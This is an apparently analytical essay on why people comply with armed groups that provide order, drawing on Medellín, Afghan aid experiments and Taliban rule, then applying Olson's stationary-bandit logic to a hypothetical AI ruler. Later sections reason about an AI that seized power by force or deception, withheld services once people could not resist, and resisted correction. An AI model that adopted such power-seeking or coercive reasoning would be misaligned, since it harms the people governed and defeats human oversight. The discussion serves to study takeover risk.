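In *Civilian alternatives to policing* (2023), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues describe how they and the city picked 80 small areas, each with up to ten blocks and 1,000 to 3,000 residents, and randomly chose 40 for extra attention. From early 2018 a full-time liaison worked in each of the 40, connecting people to mediators and family services and helping community groups solve problems themselves. A special task force gave these areas priority, and senior officials came to public meetings.

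After 20 months, the state was on average no more legitimate than in the other 40 areas, and residents did not think it responded better to disorder. There was only weak evidence that most residents had noticed the extra attention. The results differed according to how strong the state had been at the start, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. Where it had been relatively strong, its legitimacy rose by almost 10 per cent, reported crime fell by 40 per cent, and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 55 per cent. Opinions of the state got worse in areas where it had been weak, and interviews suggested that officials there had raised expectations and then failed to deliver.

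Such failures are easier to explain with Kilcullen's theory than with the idea that any service earns some goodwill. A city that promises to repair a street light encourages people to rely on the city, and they learn not to if it breaks the promise. But the split comes from comparing areas within a sample of only 80, so the comparison needs to be repeated elsewhere.

The combos hardly reacted. Some obstructed the liaisons for a few weeks, until they decided the newcomers were harmless. The experiment left policing unchanged, whereas the new borders of 1987 changed how far people were from police as well as from civilian offices. Gangs that govern to keep the police away would have little reason to respond to a mediator. But the experiment also lasted only 20 months, compared with three decades for the border changes, and the gangs might have responded if the liaisons had stayed longer.

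### Wells and elections in Afghan villages

The largest test of whether services win support comes from the Afghan government's side of the war with the Taliban. Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme, which began in 2003, asked each village to elect a council with equal numbers of men and women. The council received $200 per household, up to $60,000, to spend on projects such as wells, roads, irrigation or electricity. Foreign donors funded the programme, but villagers encountered it as the government's. American counterinsurgency doctrine held that such improvements would turn people away from insurgents.

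Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Randomized Impact Evaluation of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme*, followed 500 villages in ten districts. They paired similar villages and randomly chose one from each pair to join the programme in 2007. The others had to wait until after the final survey in 2011. Because the choice was random, later differences between the groups were probably due to the programme.

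Villages in the programme got better access to clean water and used about a quarter more electricity. While the projects were under way, people thought better of almost every part of the government, from the president down. Most of this improvement in opinion faded after the money was spent. The researchers inferred that people's view of the government depended less on having a new well than on regular services and contact with the people who provided them.

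The programme also had little effect on legitimacy in the stricter sense of belief in the government's right to rule. Villagers who received it were no more likely to say that the government should judge local crimes, set the school curriculum or collect income tax, although more of them said they had voted in the 2010 parliamentary election.

Men in these villages were less satisfied with their local leaders once the projects were finished. Beath and colleagues blamed the new councils, which existed alongside the customary authorities without a clear division of responsibilities. The foreign-sponsored jirgas in Paktya had created similar confusion about who had the final word. An aid programme can supply a useful service while making local rules less predictable.

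### Where the aid reduced violence and where it increased it

Twelve years later, the researchers published a fuller analysis of violence in the experiment. *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2025) found that the programme had reduced violence and increased support for the government in the interior of the country, but had increased violence near the Pakistani border. There were eight interior districts and two border districts, and the effects in the interior persisted for four years, according to *Development programs in war zones* (2025), a summary by the American Economic Association.

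They explain this by how much the insurgents depended on villagers. In the interior, the fighters were mostly local men who relied on villagers for food, shelter and information. Villagers whose opinion of the government improved could withhold that help. Near the border, more of the fighters came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan. They did not need the villagers' help, so they were freer to attack the projects and intimidate the people who benefited from them.

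That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Villages were chosen at random to get the money, but the presence of foreign fighters in a district was not random. With only two border districts, anything else they had in common could be responsible. An earlier version of the paper, *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, attributed the lack of an effect in some areas to high levels of violence at the start. By 2025 the researchers had tested that explanation, along with ethnicity and opium production, and rejected it.

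The lasting support in the interior seems to conflict with the fading approval in the 2013 report. That report averaged all ten districts, so poor results near the border may have hidden lasting gains elsewhere, though differences in how the two analyses measured support could also contribute. *Winning Hearts and Minds?*, the researchers' first draft, explains that they left out the southern provinces because of poor security. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about places such as Helmand, where the Taliban were strong enough to prevent a survey team from working.

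Other aid programmes have had equally uneven results. One study found that small projects paid for by American commanders in Iraq reduced violence only after the troop increase of 2007, which fits Kilcullen's view that goodwill achieves little without force. In the Philippines, a programme much like the Afghan one made violence worse. Such conclusions come from a narrow range of countries, however. Zürcher (2020) reviewed 32 of the better studies of aid and violence, and 21 of the 36 programmes they covered were in Afghanistan or Iraq.

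### Rebel courts and victory

Tom Ginsburg's comparison of civil wars did not find that rebels with courts won more often than rebels without them. This counts against the claim that governing well decides wars, but less against the claim that courts produce obedience, because a movement may settle a district's land disputes for years and then lose to an army with aircraft.

The comparison may also mix cases that affect the result in opposite directions, since strong rebels can open courts because they hold territory, while weak ones may open them because they need support. *Rebel Justice during Armed Conflict*, which uses data from 1946 to 2011, also covers many forms of justice, including ad hoc trials, truth commissions, amnesties and reparations. Averaging a group that once held a trial in a forest with one that sends rotating judges to hundreds of villages could easily hide an effect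 of the better courts.

In a review of the legal scholar René Provost's book on rebel courts, Ginsburg (2022) writes that these courts can help rebels extend their legitimacy, provide a basic service and control their own men. He also repeats a story he heard about a truck driver who paid customs duty to Islamic State and then drove into government territory. The Iraqi officials at the next checkpoint accepted the receipt and did not charge him again. If the story is true, the driver could follow one workable set of rules across both territories while the two sides were still fighting.

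### Which parts of the theory survive

These studies largely do not test Kilcullen's central claim that people obey the armed group whose rules they find most dependable. None of them measured both how reliably a ruler punished only those who broke its rules and whom people then obeyed. Revkin measured who stayed, the Medellín survey measured how often somebody came to help, and the Afghan programme paid for wells. The studies do back two of his supporting claims, that people compare a ruler with the available alternatives and that they will live by the rules of one they dislike. The decline in land disputes after Taliban judges arrived remains better evidence for the value of dependable rules than anything from Mosul or Medellín.

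The evidence that services make people loyal is much weaker. In Afghanistan, approval mostly faded when the projects ended, and in Medellín, gangs that governed more were not trusted more. The main exception is the Afghan interior, where the gains lasted, but villagers there had received a grant, an elected council and a say in how to spend the money all at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Kilcullen's claim that people come to support a group because of the order it creates goes beyond this evidence, though his narrower claim about compliance does not depend on that one being true.

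His account of competition needs the most revision. He expected one system of rules to dominate a population and its area, but in Medellín the state and the gangs can both govern more on the same block for decades, and residents use whichever suits the problem. Better government does sometimes displace an armed group, as it seems to have done in the Afghan interior. Blattman and colleagues suggest that rural insurgents give way more readily than city gangs because they depend less on income tied to a particular place. They also warn that if a city cut its gangs' drug income, the gangs might lose their reason for keeping order and simply extort. Gangs in El Salvador, which have almost no retail drug trade to protect, have provided little order and made no effort to win residents' loyalty.

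## Why rulers provide order, and what happens when they need nothing from the ruled

Kilcullen's theory explains why people obey a group that provides order, but it assumes that some group will want to provide it. Medellín's gangs did so to protect their drug sales, and a ruler without such a business would need another reason.

Rulers can have three reasons for keeping order. They may live off what people produce, so that peace makes them richer. They may need people's help, or at least their silence, against rivals and informers. Or they may care how people live. One act can serve all three purposes, as when a Taliban judge who ended a land feud left two families with more to tax, gave the winners a reason not to help the government, and did what he believed God required. The three motives lead rulers to act differently only when circumstances change. A ruler with another source of income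 no longer needs people's taxes, and one with no enemies left no longer needs their silence. A ruler who cared how people live could still care after both changes.

### Olson's stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known account of the revenue motive. His *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) describes Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who ruled much of China in the 1920s. Feng's subjects paid heavy taxes, yet most apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. This puzzled Olson because the bandits moved on after stealing, while Feng stayed and kept taxing.

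Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next gang will take it. People who expect to lose their harvest plant very little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out can take a regular share instead. People then have a reason to plant, and part of a large harvest is worth more to the bandit than all of a tiny one. He also gains by preventing murder, because it reduces the number of people he can tax. Olson called this kind of ruler a "stationary bandit" and his stake in the whole territory's output an "encompassing interest". He compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

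The revenue motive depends on people producing more than they need to live. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer or enslave one another, because captives could not produce enough surplus to justify guarding them. The motive also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. An autocrat who expects to be gone in a year gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. Olson concludes that an autocrat with no reason to consider future output has the incentives of a roving bandit.

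In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that much of this argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved tens of millions of the people whose work supported his state. Olson recognised that dictators want armies, prestige and territory as well as palaces, and all of these cost money. But a ruler who needs his subjects' output may destroy it through error or conviction.

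### What one unit of order is worth to a ruler

In an invented example, a ruler takes 40 per cent of a territory's output in tax, and one unit spent on courts and patrols raises output by three units. The ruler gets back 1.2 units and so profits from the spending. By Olson's general rule, a self-interested ruler keeps spending until the last unit spent raises output by one divided by the ruler's share, which is 2.5 units at 40 per cent. The ruler will therefore not fund a project that returns two units for each unit spent, even though the territory as a whole would gain from it.

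A ruler that wants nothing people produce gains nothing when they produce more. It has a selfish reason to spend on order only if doing so saves it a larger expense from resistance, such as repairing sabotaged power lines.

| Ruler's situation | Gain in tax | Resistance avoided | Gain or loss after spending one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 40% of output and faces no resistance | 1.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
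| Takes 10% of output and faces no resistance | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Takes nothing, and order prevents costly sabotage | 0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Takes nothing, and sabotage has become easy to stop | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The same spending would raise output by three units in every row. In the last row, people would keep the whole increase, but the ruler has no selfish reason to pay for it.

The third row may also overstate how attractive order is to the ruler, because the ruler could have a cheaper way to stop sabotage. If one unit spent on guards and cameras saves two units, the ruler will buy those first, which may leave little sabotage for courts and services to prevent. Repression can also stop people working, which gives a ruler that lives on taxes some reason to avoid it, but not a ruler that doesn't need their work.

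### Afghanistan without a rival government

The Taliban have ruled Afghanistan without a rival government since August 2021, which gives some idea of what happens to order when rulers no longer compete to provide it. It is only a partial test because the Taliban still need taxes and human fighters, and the local branch of Islamic State still attacks them.

Afghans are much less likely to die in war than they used to be. Kerami (2026), in *Taliban claims five years of peace in Afghanistan*, notes that one widely used set of conflict data suggests the country has been at peace since 2022. He says deaths fell because the Taliban, who had carried out most of the suicide attacks and roadside bombings, stopped once they gained power. Obeying the government used to be risky because the Taliban might punish people for it, but that risk disappeared when the Taliban became the government.

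Other dangers remain. The Afghan human rights group Rawadari counted 617 people killed and 537 injured in 2025, according to Jafari's *Taliban's 2025 Crackdown*, and Pakistani air strikes caused 324 of these casualties. Crime may also have risen. Recorded crimes increased from 10,834 in the year to March 2022 to 17,320 in the year to March 2025, according to Taliban interior ministry figures cited in IANS's *Rising crimes under Taliban rule in Afghanistan challenge claims of restored security* (2026). Thefts doubled, and murders rose by about 15 per cent. But the Taliban took over midway through the first year, when the police probably recorded fewer crimes than usual, so the real increase could be much smaller.

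The Taliban's Supreme Court told Pajhwok Afghan News that judges had dealt with 70,376 cases in a single quarter (*Afghan courts handled over 70,000 cases in 3 months*, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how well the courts work. In 2024, The Diplomat reported that some Afghans praised the Taliban's courts for clearing old cases quickly and considered them less corrupt than the previous government's.

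There is also evidence that verdicts have become less predictable. In Amnesty International's *Afghanistan*, a review of four years of Taliban justice, a former judge explains that courts in different districts rely on different works of Islamic law and may reach opposite verdicts on the same crime. A former prosecutor describes judges searching through religious texts mid-trial for a passage that fitted the case. Baczko, by contrast, found that the wartime courts were consistent. The Taliban may have run short of well-trained judges when they had to cover the whole country and every kind of crime. However, nobody has measured both periods in the same way. Amnesty's witnesses had worked for the old system and had reason to judge its replacement harshly, while researchers often heard about the wartime courts from people who had chosen to use them.

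Officials outside the courts also punish people. Amu TV, an Afghan broadcaster in exile, cites a United Nations report that says police, intelligence officers and morality inspectors question suspects, decide their guilt and punish them, often within a day and with no right of appeal. The law is unclear even for land disputes, which the wartime courts handled best. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) says that Afghanistan has had no clear legal framework for property since 2021 and that many people take their disputes to informal mediators.

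In January 2026 Afghanistan's Supreme Court sent every court a new decree on criminal cases, which, according to UN Secretary-General (2026), extended the death penalty to more offences. A single written code could make verdicts both more uniform and harsher. Under Kilcullen's theory, that would be an improvement in order, even if most Afghans thought it made things worse.

### Restrictions that bring in no revenue

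The Taliban's treatment of women is hard to explain by the kind of self-interest Olson describes. Kerami counts more than 100 decrees that violate women's rights and about 2.2 million girls shut out of secondary school. The UN mission's (UNAMA) update *Human Rights Situation in Afghanistan* (2026) cites media reports that the Taliban removed women from the civil service payroll in January. A government that wanted the largest possible tax revenue would not limit the schooling of half the population and keep most women from working.

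The restrictions do not win support either. UN Women's *Four years after Taliban takeover, Afghans overwhelmingly back girls' education* (2025) reports a door-to-door survey of more than 2,000 people in which 92 per cent said it was important for girls to continue their schooling. Even among rural men, 87 per cent agreed.

The Taliban seem to have acted from conviction all along, rather than imposing these rules because they no longer had to compete for the population. They had also banned girls' schooling in the 1990s, while they were still fighting the Northern Alliance, and Jackson found no secondary schools open to girls in their wartime strongholds. Victory let them apply their convictions everywhere, and left families without a government-held town where their daughters could go to school.

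These rules also make life less safe for people who try to stay out of trouble. UN News' *A hijab inspection, a slap, a warning letter* (2026) describes officials who stopped a woman buying groceries alone, then slapped the shopkeeper who had served her and took him in for questioning. Women have few ways to complain. According to KabulNow's *Afghan Women Four Times Less Likely Than Men to Access Justice Mechanisms* (2026), more than half the women interviewed for a UN study said their access to formal justice had worsened over the previous year.

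Some Afghans resist the Taliban even though they have no other government to turn to. Semple's *Afghans' Liminal Civil Resistance to Taliban Rule* identifies at least 13 forms of civil resistance, including women's activism against the education ban, and finds that outbursts have become more frequent since late 2025. The Taliban also still want public approval. According to BTI, a governance index produced by a German foundation, they promote their security record to gain legitimacy at home, but poverty and Islamic State attacks undermine the effort.

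### What Afghans tell interviewers

Surveys give a more favourable picture of safety than human rights reports do. The polling company Ipsos telephoned 600 people in January and February for the Austrian Federal Office for Immigration and Asylum's *Afghanistan Socio-Economic Survey 2026* (2026). Of these, 58 per cent said they felt very safe in their neighbourhood and 35 per cent rather safe. Women's answers were only slightly less positive than men's.

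The survey covered only people aged 16 to 35 who had phones and lived in three large cities, and only 210 of them were women. The question was about the neighbourhood, not the government, so a woman could say she felt safe on her street and still be afraid of the inspectors at the market. Some people may also have been unwilling to tell a stranger on the phone that they felt unsafe.

*Afghan Youth Attitudes On Afghanistan's Future* (Ahmadi, Worden and Muzhgan Y., 2025) reports much unhappier answers from longer interviews with a few dozen Afghans aged 18 to 30. Many said that bribes, personal interests or loyalty to the Taliban influenced judges. None of those interviewed could name a national leader or movement that represented them. But the researchers found participants through professional networks and personal referrals, and avoided known Taliban members for safety. The interviews therefore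 help explain why some young Afghans are unhappy, but cannot show how many are.

Comparing opinion before and after the takeover is even harder. D3 Systems switched from visiting people to telephoning them after August 2021, according to its *Afghan Futures Wave 29 Current Conditions Highlights 2025* (2025), so any difference from its earlier results may reflect the new method. The answers on girls' schooling are probably the most trustworthy of these findings, because fear of the Taliban would have led people to hide support for it. Even so, some may have told UN Women what they thought it wanted to hear.

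Strong evidence shows that fewer Afghans now die in the war, and moderately good evidence shows that city dwellers feel safe near home. The evidence on what share of the population approves of the Taliban is too weak to give an answer.

### Gradual disempowerment

The Taliban can ignore their subjects' wishes on many matters, but they still need some of those subjects to pay taxes and fight for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them in these ways, and that AI could end that dependence.

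Governments need productive workers to tax, which gives them a reason to pay for schools and protect business. They need soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. They also need officials to carry out their orders, and officials can soften a harsh rule or quietly fail to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that these pressures may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. They are easy to overlook because every government so far has faced them.

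AI could weaken each of these reasons for rulers to provide order. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on their output could replace taxes on wages, and a government would lose less by neglecting its schools. Automated police and weapons would not refuse orders out of sympathy. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it grew, removing the threat of revolt that Kulveit and colleagues regard as people's last resort.

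In this scenario, governments adopt AI because it is cheaper and because rival states are adopting it, and people keep voting while their votes matter less. This can happen without anyone losing a war to a machine. Kulveit and colleagues think life could still look good for a time, with less crime and more efficient services. An AI ruler that had taken power by force or deception would need people just as little, but there would have been no gradual transition.

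Governments already spend heavily on people who contribute little to the treasury, such as pensioners and people too ill to work, so public spending does not simply follow usefulness. But pensioners vote, and many people who cannot work have relatives who vote, pay taxes and serve in the police. This spending therefore does not show what a government would do if it did not need those relatives either.

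### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing parallel is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on outside income, such as oil sales, instead of taxes on its citizens. They draw on 1987 work by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. Citizens who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

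Political scientists disagree about whether oil itself makes governments less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did start to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of profits that had gone to foreign companies.

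The Gulf monarchies also make it harder to use oil states to predict neglect. They tax their citizens lightly and allow them little political power, but provide healthcare, subsidised electricity and public jobs. Citizens may therefore lose influence because of oil money and still receive services.

Fear of revolt helps to explain the generosity. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Its rulers didn't need taxes from their subjects, but they did need their subjects not to revolt. They also depended on human soldiers, as every oil-funded government still does. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when a ruler doesn't need taxes, but not what would happen if the ruler also had nothing to fear.

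### Good order while people are still a threat

An AI ruler might govern well for as long as people could harm it. At first it might need human technicians to maintain power stations and might be unable to guard every cable. Providing reliable water and fair rules could then prevent strikes and sabotage with little effort. If robots later took over the repairs and surveillance improved, the ruler could stop providing water and fair rules without any change in its goals, which would move it from the third row of the table to the fourth.

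If an AI ruler had served people dependably for ten years, they would have good reason to expect the same the next day, but much less reason to expect it once they could no longer resist. An AI that cared about them and one that merely feared them might behave identically during those ten years.

People could not fully rely on a promise to keep providing order. Olson argues that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because no judge or other power in the country can enforce them. He thought subjects benefited when a king expected to rule for a long time and pass the throne to his children, since the king then cared about future tax revenue. An AI might expect to last much longer than any dynasty, but this would reassure people only if it would still want something they produced.

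Besides withdrawing its help, the ruler might take resources that people need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. A ruler that wanted more electricity for its own purposes might see farmland as a site for solar panels, and leaving the land for growing food would then mean giving up that electricity.

People's numbers alone might not deter an AI ruler. Olson points out that most subjects of a cruel ruler do not revolt even when all of them would benefit, because each rebel takes the full risk for a tiny share of the gain. A few organised resisters who could damage something the AI needed would threaten it more than millions of unhappy people acting separately.

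### If provision is cheap or the AI values it

An AI ruler that needed nothing from people might still keep them alive if doing so used almost none of its resources, because even a small risk of attack could justify it. Suppose it thought there was one chance in a thousand that cutting off a city's water would provoke an attack in which it would lose 5,000 units of resources. The expected loss would be five units, so it would keep the water running if that took fewer than five. It would stop only if it became very confident that people were harmless, or if the resources became more valuable for something else.

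A small amount of concern could have the same effect. Suppose the AI valued each unit of benefit to people at one-thousandth of a unit to itself. If using one unit of its resources to supply clean water gave people 2,000 units of benefit, the AI would value that benefit at two units and would supply the water even if nobody could threaten it. A ruler that neither cared about people nor feared them would have no reason to use even a tiny amount of resources on them. But a misaligned AI need not be indifferent. Its developers might have trained it to keep essential services running, and that part of the training might have worked even though they failed to make it accept correction.

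Human donors do sometimes support people from whom they collect nothing. Kerami reports that billions of dollars in foreign aid continued to reach Afghanistan after the Taliban's victory, and that Afghans still rely on aid for basic healthcare. Besides being concerned for Afghans, the donors may also have wanted to limit migration and terrorism. Afghans had no means of making foreign taxpayers continue the aid, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes deep cuts to it in 2025. In the Austrian survey, the share of young city dwellers who could both obtain and afford vaccinations fell from 68 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026, though the survey does not establish that the cuts caused the fall.

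How a ruler treats people it cares about also depends on what it thinks is good for them. Many Taliban leaders probably believe their restrictions protect women, although nearly everyone in the UN Women survey wanted girls to stay in school. An AI that valued human safety above everything might supply food, water and medicine indefinitely while forbidding people to travel or to build anything it considered dangerous.

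## Could an AI running essential systems provide predictable order?

An AI ruler that had a reason to keep providing for people would also have to be capable of it. The argument that people would then obey it by default has three premises:

1. An AI ruler could run essential systems predictably.
2. People comply with whoever runs essential systems predictably.
3. Resisters could not offer a rival order.

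If all three are true, most people would comply with an AI ruler.

Kilcullen was writing about rules and penalties, so his theory gives no reason to believe the second premise if "predictably" means only that the lights stay on. A power company can run for ten years without a fault and never tell its customers what would get them arrested. If "predictably" refers to order in Kilcullen's sense, the first premise claims much more than that a machine could run a power station.

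### The four parts of predictable order

Order that people can plan their lives around has at least four parts, and human rulers have provided each of them.

| Part | What people can count on | A human example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady supply | Water, power and food arrive as usual | Islamic State made water and electricity early priorities in places it captured |
| Rules known in advance | They can tell which acts are safe before they act | The Taliban's edict of 1996 listed what they prohibited |
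| Consistent enforcement | The same act brings the same consequence, whoever commits it | A Kingston don had one of his own gunmen killed for breaking a rule |
| Settlement of disputes | A quarrel ends with a decision that lasts | A Taliban judge ruled on who owned the vineyard in Andar |

Running a power grid provides only steady supply, which is probably the easiest part of order for an AI to provide but has done the least to win people over. The best evidence that order changes how people behave is that violent land disputes fell after Taliban judges arrived. The approval that the Afghan government gained from wells mostly faded. People might still comply with an AI because they depended on the supply.

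### How much of the grid AI runs

In 2025 and 2026, AI on the power grid has mostly advised people. One of the most advanced examples is at the California Independent System Operator, which coordinates the grid across much of the western United States. Owners of power stations and transmission lines ask the operator's permission before they take equipment out of service, and it receives more than 700 new requests a day. Analysts spend a total of about 40 hours reviewing the requests for each day of outages.

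Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a group of AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision) that now help with this work. Every night they go through more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual. Human reviewers see the evidence and decide. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and gives no figure for how often the agents are wrong.

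Other grid operators use AI to advise their staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, explains how machine learning can give operators real-time recommendations. Larson reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) that the US Department of Energy was funding similar tools. Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first.

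Security officials want humans to keep the final say. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote the guidance *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with seven other agencies, including the NSA, which announced it in December 2025 (NSA, 2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. According to the guidance, the AI closest to this equipment is usually a small predictive model that spots faults or balances loads, while large language models mostly stay on the business side. It says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they can make things up. It also tells operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a human is involved.

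The guidance is a year old and AI has improved quickly since, so it is better evidence of how much humans still do than of what AI could do. Nobody has let an AI run a large grid alone, and AI's record as an adviser isn't enough to show whether it could.

Supply also depends on workers outside the control room. Unless an AI ruler had robots that could replace a transformer or clear a blocked intake, it would need line crews, plant engineers and fuel drivers to keep coming to work. The first premise would then depend on some of the compliance that the conclusion predicts. The argument may still hold, since an AI ruler might need to pay or threaten only a small part of the population to keep everyone else supplied. But it would have to win over or coerce those workers before it had shown anyone that it could provide order.

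### When one system runs everything

Food and medicine reach people through supply chains that already rely heavily on automation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyzes how AI failures might spread and distinguishes two ways that several services could fail together. They may share a weakness (a common-mode failure), or one failure may cause the next (a cascade), as when a power cut disables the telephones and repair crews cannot coordinate. The analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how likely either is.

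Common-mode failure is a particular concern with an AI ruler. Ten water companies with human managers will tend to make different mistakes at different times, but one AI running all ten could make the same mistake in every city on the same night. The AI might perform better than the companies on average but much worse on its worst day. People under its rule might go years without a fault and then lose several services at once.

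Using many different AI systems and keeping backup equipment that works without them would both reduce this risk. An AI ruler that wanted its supply to be dependable would have reason to do both. But the backup equipment could also help people manage without the AI, so the ruler might prefer not to have it.

### Easy questions asked more than once

Average performance can also hide unreliability in a single model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam* that AI models have made breakthroughs in mathematics but still fail at tasks most people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam.

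The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and related questions, the same five averaged 86 per cent, with scores from about 80 to 92 per cent. The weakest of the 18 scored less than 19 per cent.

Some drop is mathematically expected. If a system is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it has an 89 per cent chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 61 per cent chance of getting sixteen. A ruler that makes thousands of decisions a day would make some mistakes even if it were very likely to get each one right.

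Kelly and colleagues state that they measured whether answers were correct, not whether a service stayed up, so the 14 per cent error rate does not show how often an AI-run grid would fail. Each test was a single question without outside tools, whereas an AI running a grid could check its work against sensors and conventional simulations. Grid operators also keep spare generating capacity, so a poor forecast would not necessarily cause a blackout. The questions were also unusually likely to expose failures, because each family of questions started from one that at least one of five models had got wrong during development. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved seeing things in pictures, while much of the information in a control room is numerical.

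Running a grid is also harder than answering test questions because one bad switching command can overload other lines, while a wrong answer on a test does not affect the next question. The nine agencies warn that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can get worse before operators notice them.

The test by Kelly and colleagues is more useful as a warning that ability at hard tasks does not guarantee reliability at easy ones. An AI able to take power from humans would presumably be extraordinarily capable, but it might still be unreliable at keeping the water clean. This gap may close, though, and an AI ruler could hand routine work to simpler software that does the same thing every time.

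### Could people know an AI's rules?

People could follow an AI ruler's rules without understanding how it worked, just as drivers follow traffic laws without understanding how police officers think. They would need to know what it prohibited and what would happen if they disobeyed. An AI could publish a short list of rules in every local language. It might also answer questions at any hour, which few human rulers have done, so a farmer could ask whether a new well was allowed before digging it.

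This would work best for rules that leave little to judgement, such as a curfew at ten o'clock. A rule against "endangering the network" would be much harder to follow, because people would have to guess what the AI would classify as dangerous. People usually learn what vague rules mean from what happens to their neighbours, but they can do so only if they know why a neighbour got into trouble.

The decisions of current AI systems are often difficult to check or explain. The guidance from the nine agencies says that language models and other complex systems can be hard to audit, and that it is an open question whether the tools for explaining their decisions are good enough for industrial equipment. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why."

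Punishing people by cutting off their power would also cause confusion, because they could mistake a fault for a punishment. Suppose that in one month faults cut off 50 homes in a city and the AI deliberately cuts off ten others for breaking rules. If a family loses power, the chance that a fault is the cause is five in six, but without an explanation the family may wonder what it did wrong. The AI could send a message giving the reason, but this would help only if people believed it, and they might doubt it if a false explanation could hide a breakdown.

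AI in public administration has so far been even less transparent. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025) reports that New York's state comptroller found agencies using AI for purposes from prison surveillance to elder care without a list of the systems in use. None of the agencies had regularly checked its AI for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City has only partly carried out recommendations the comptroller made in 2023.

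The audits show that using AI does not by itself make a government's decisions easier to predict. Residents can hardly learn how a system will treat them if the agency using it has not listed or tested it. But those lapses are failures of human management, and an AI ruler might keep perfect records of its own systems.

### Would the rules stay the same?

An AI ruler could publish clear rules on Monday and replace them on Tuesday. Human governments also change their rules, but they usually have to draft a law, pass it and tell thousands of officials to apply it, which gives people time to find out. An AI could change the rules applied at every office and checkpoint within minutes. It could correct an unjust rule just as quickly, but people could rely on the rules only if the AI refrained from changing them so fast.

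Rules can also change without anyone announcing it. The nine agencies list "model drift" among the risks of AI in industry, meaning that a model becomes less accurate as the world changes from what its training data showed. A ruler's model might learn to recognise sabotage from one winter's records and then mistake ordinary repairs for sabotage the next. A new version of the model might also apply the same written rule more strictly, so that some behaviour that used to be safe no longer was.

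One remedy is to put the rules into ordinary software that gives the same result every time. A fixed program could cut the electricity ration of any household that used more than a set amount, and residents could work out the consequences themselves. But it would also cut the ration of a family that exceeded the limit because a sick relative needed a breathing machine. Handling that case sensibly takes judgement, which is harder to predict. Human legal systems have the same trade-off, but people have long experience of how human judges tend to use their discretion.

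### Treating like cases alike

An AI might enforce its rules more consistently than people do. It would have no relatives to favour and no need for bribes, and the same model could judge cases in every district. Human judgement is often inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which presents a way for AI to conduct exams, collects evidence on human examiners. In British clinical exams for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. In computing, 28 people who graded the same work with shared instructions hardly agreed at all, and they were inconsistent when they regraded work they had marked earlier. The paper uses these findings to argue that both human and AI examiners need testing.

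Humanity's First Exam is more relevant to predictable government than to predictable electricity supply. Its families of similar questions test something close to consistent rule enforcement, which requires treating similar cases alike. A model that answers one version of an easy question correctly and fails another might also excuse one shopkeeper and fine the next for the same act. Engineers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same model can respond differently to identical facts. They can reduce this randomness, but irrelevant details could still change the answer.

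An AI can also be consistently wrong. A thousand police officers make different errors, some of which cancel out across a city, but a single model that misunderstood a common local custom would punish everyone who followed it. That might still count as order in Kilcullen's sense, since people could learn to avoid the custom, but only if they could tell which custom the model was punishing.

After reaching a correct verdict, a ruler still has to find the person and impose the penalty, since someone who is told of a fine by text message can ignore it. Police officers, bailiffs and prison guards do this work today. An AI ruler without machines or human followers to do it would have to rely on penalties it could impose from a distance, such as freezing bank accounts or cutting off services.

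### An AI that graded students and humans who heard appeals

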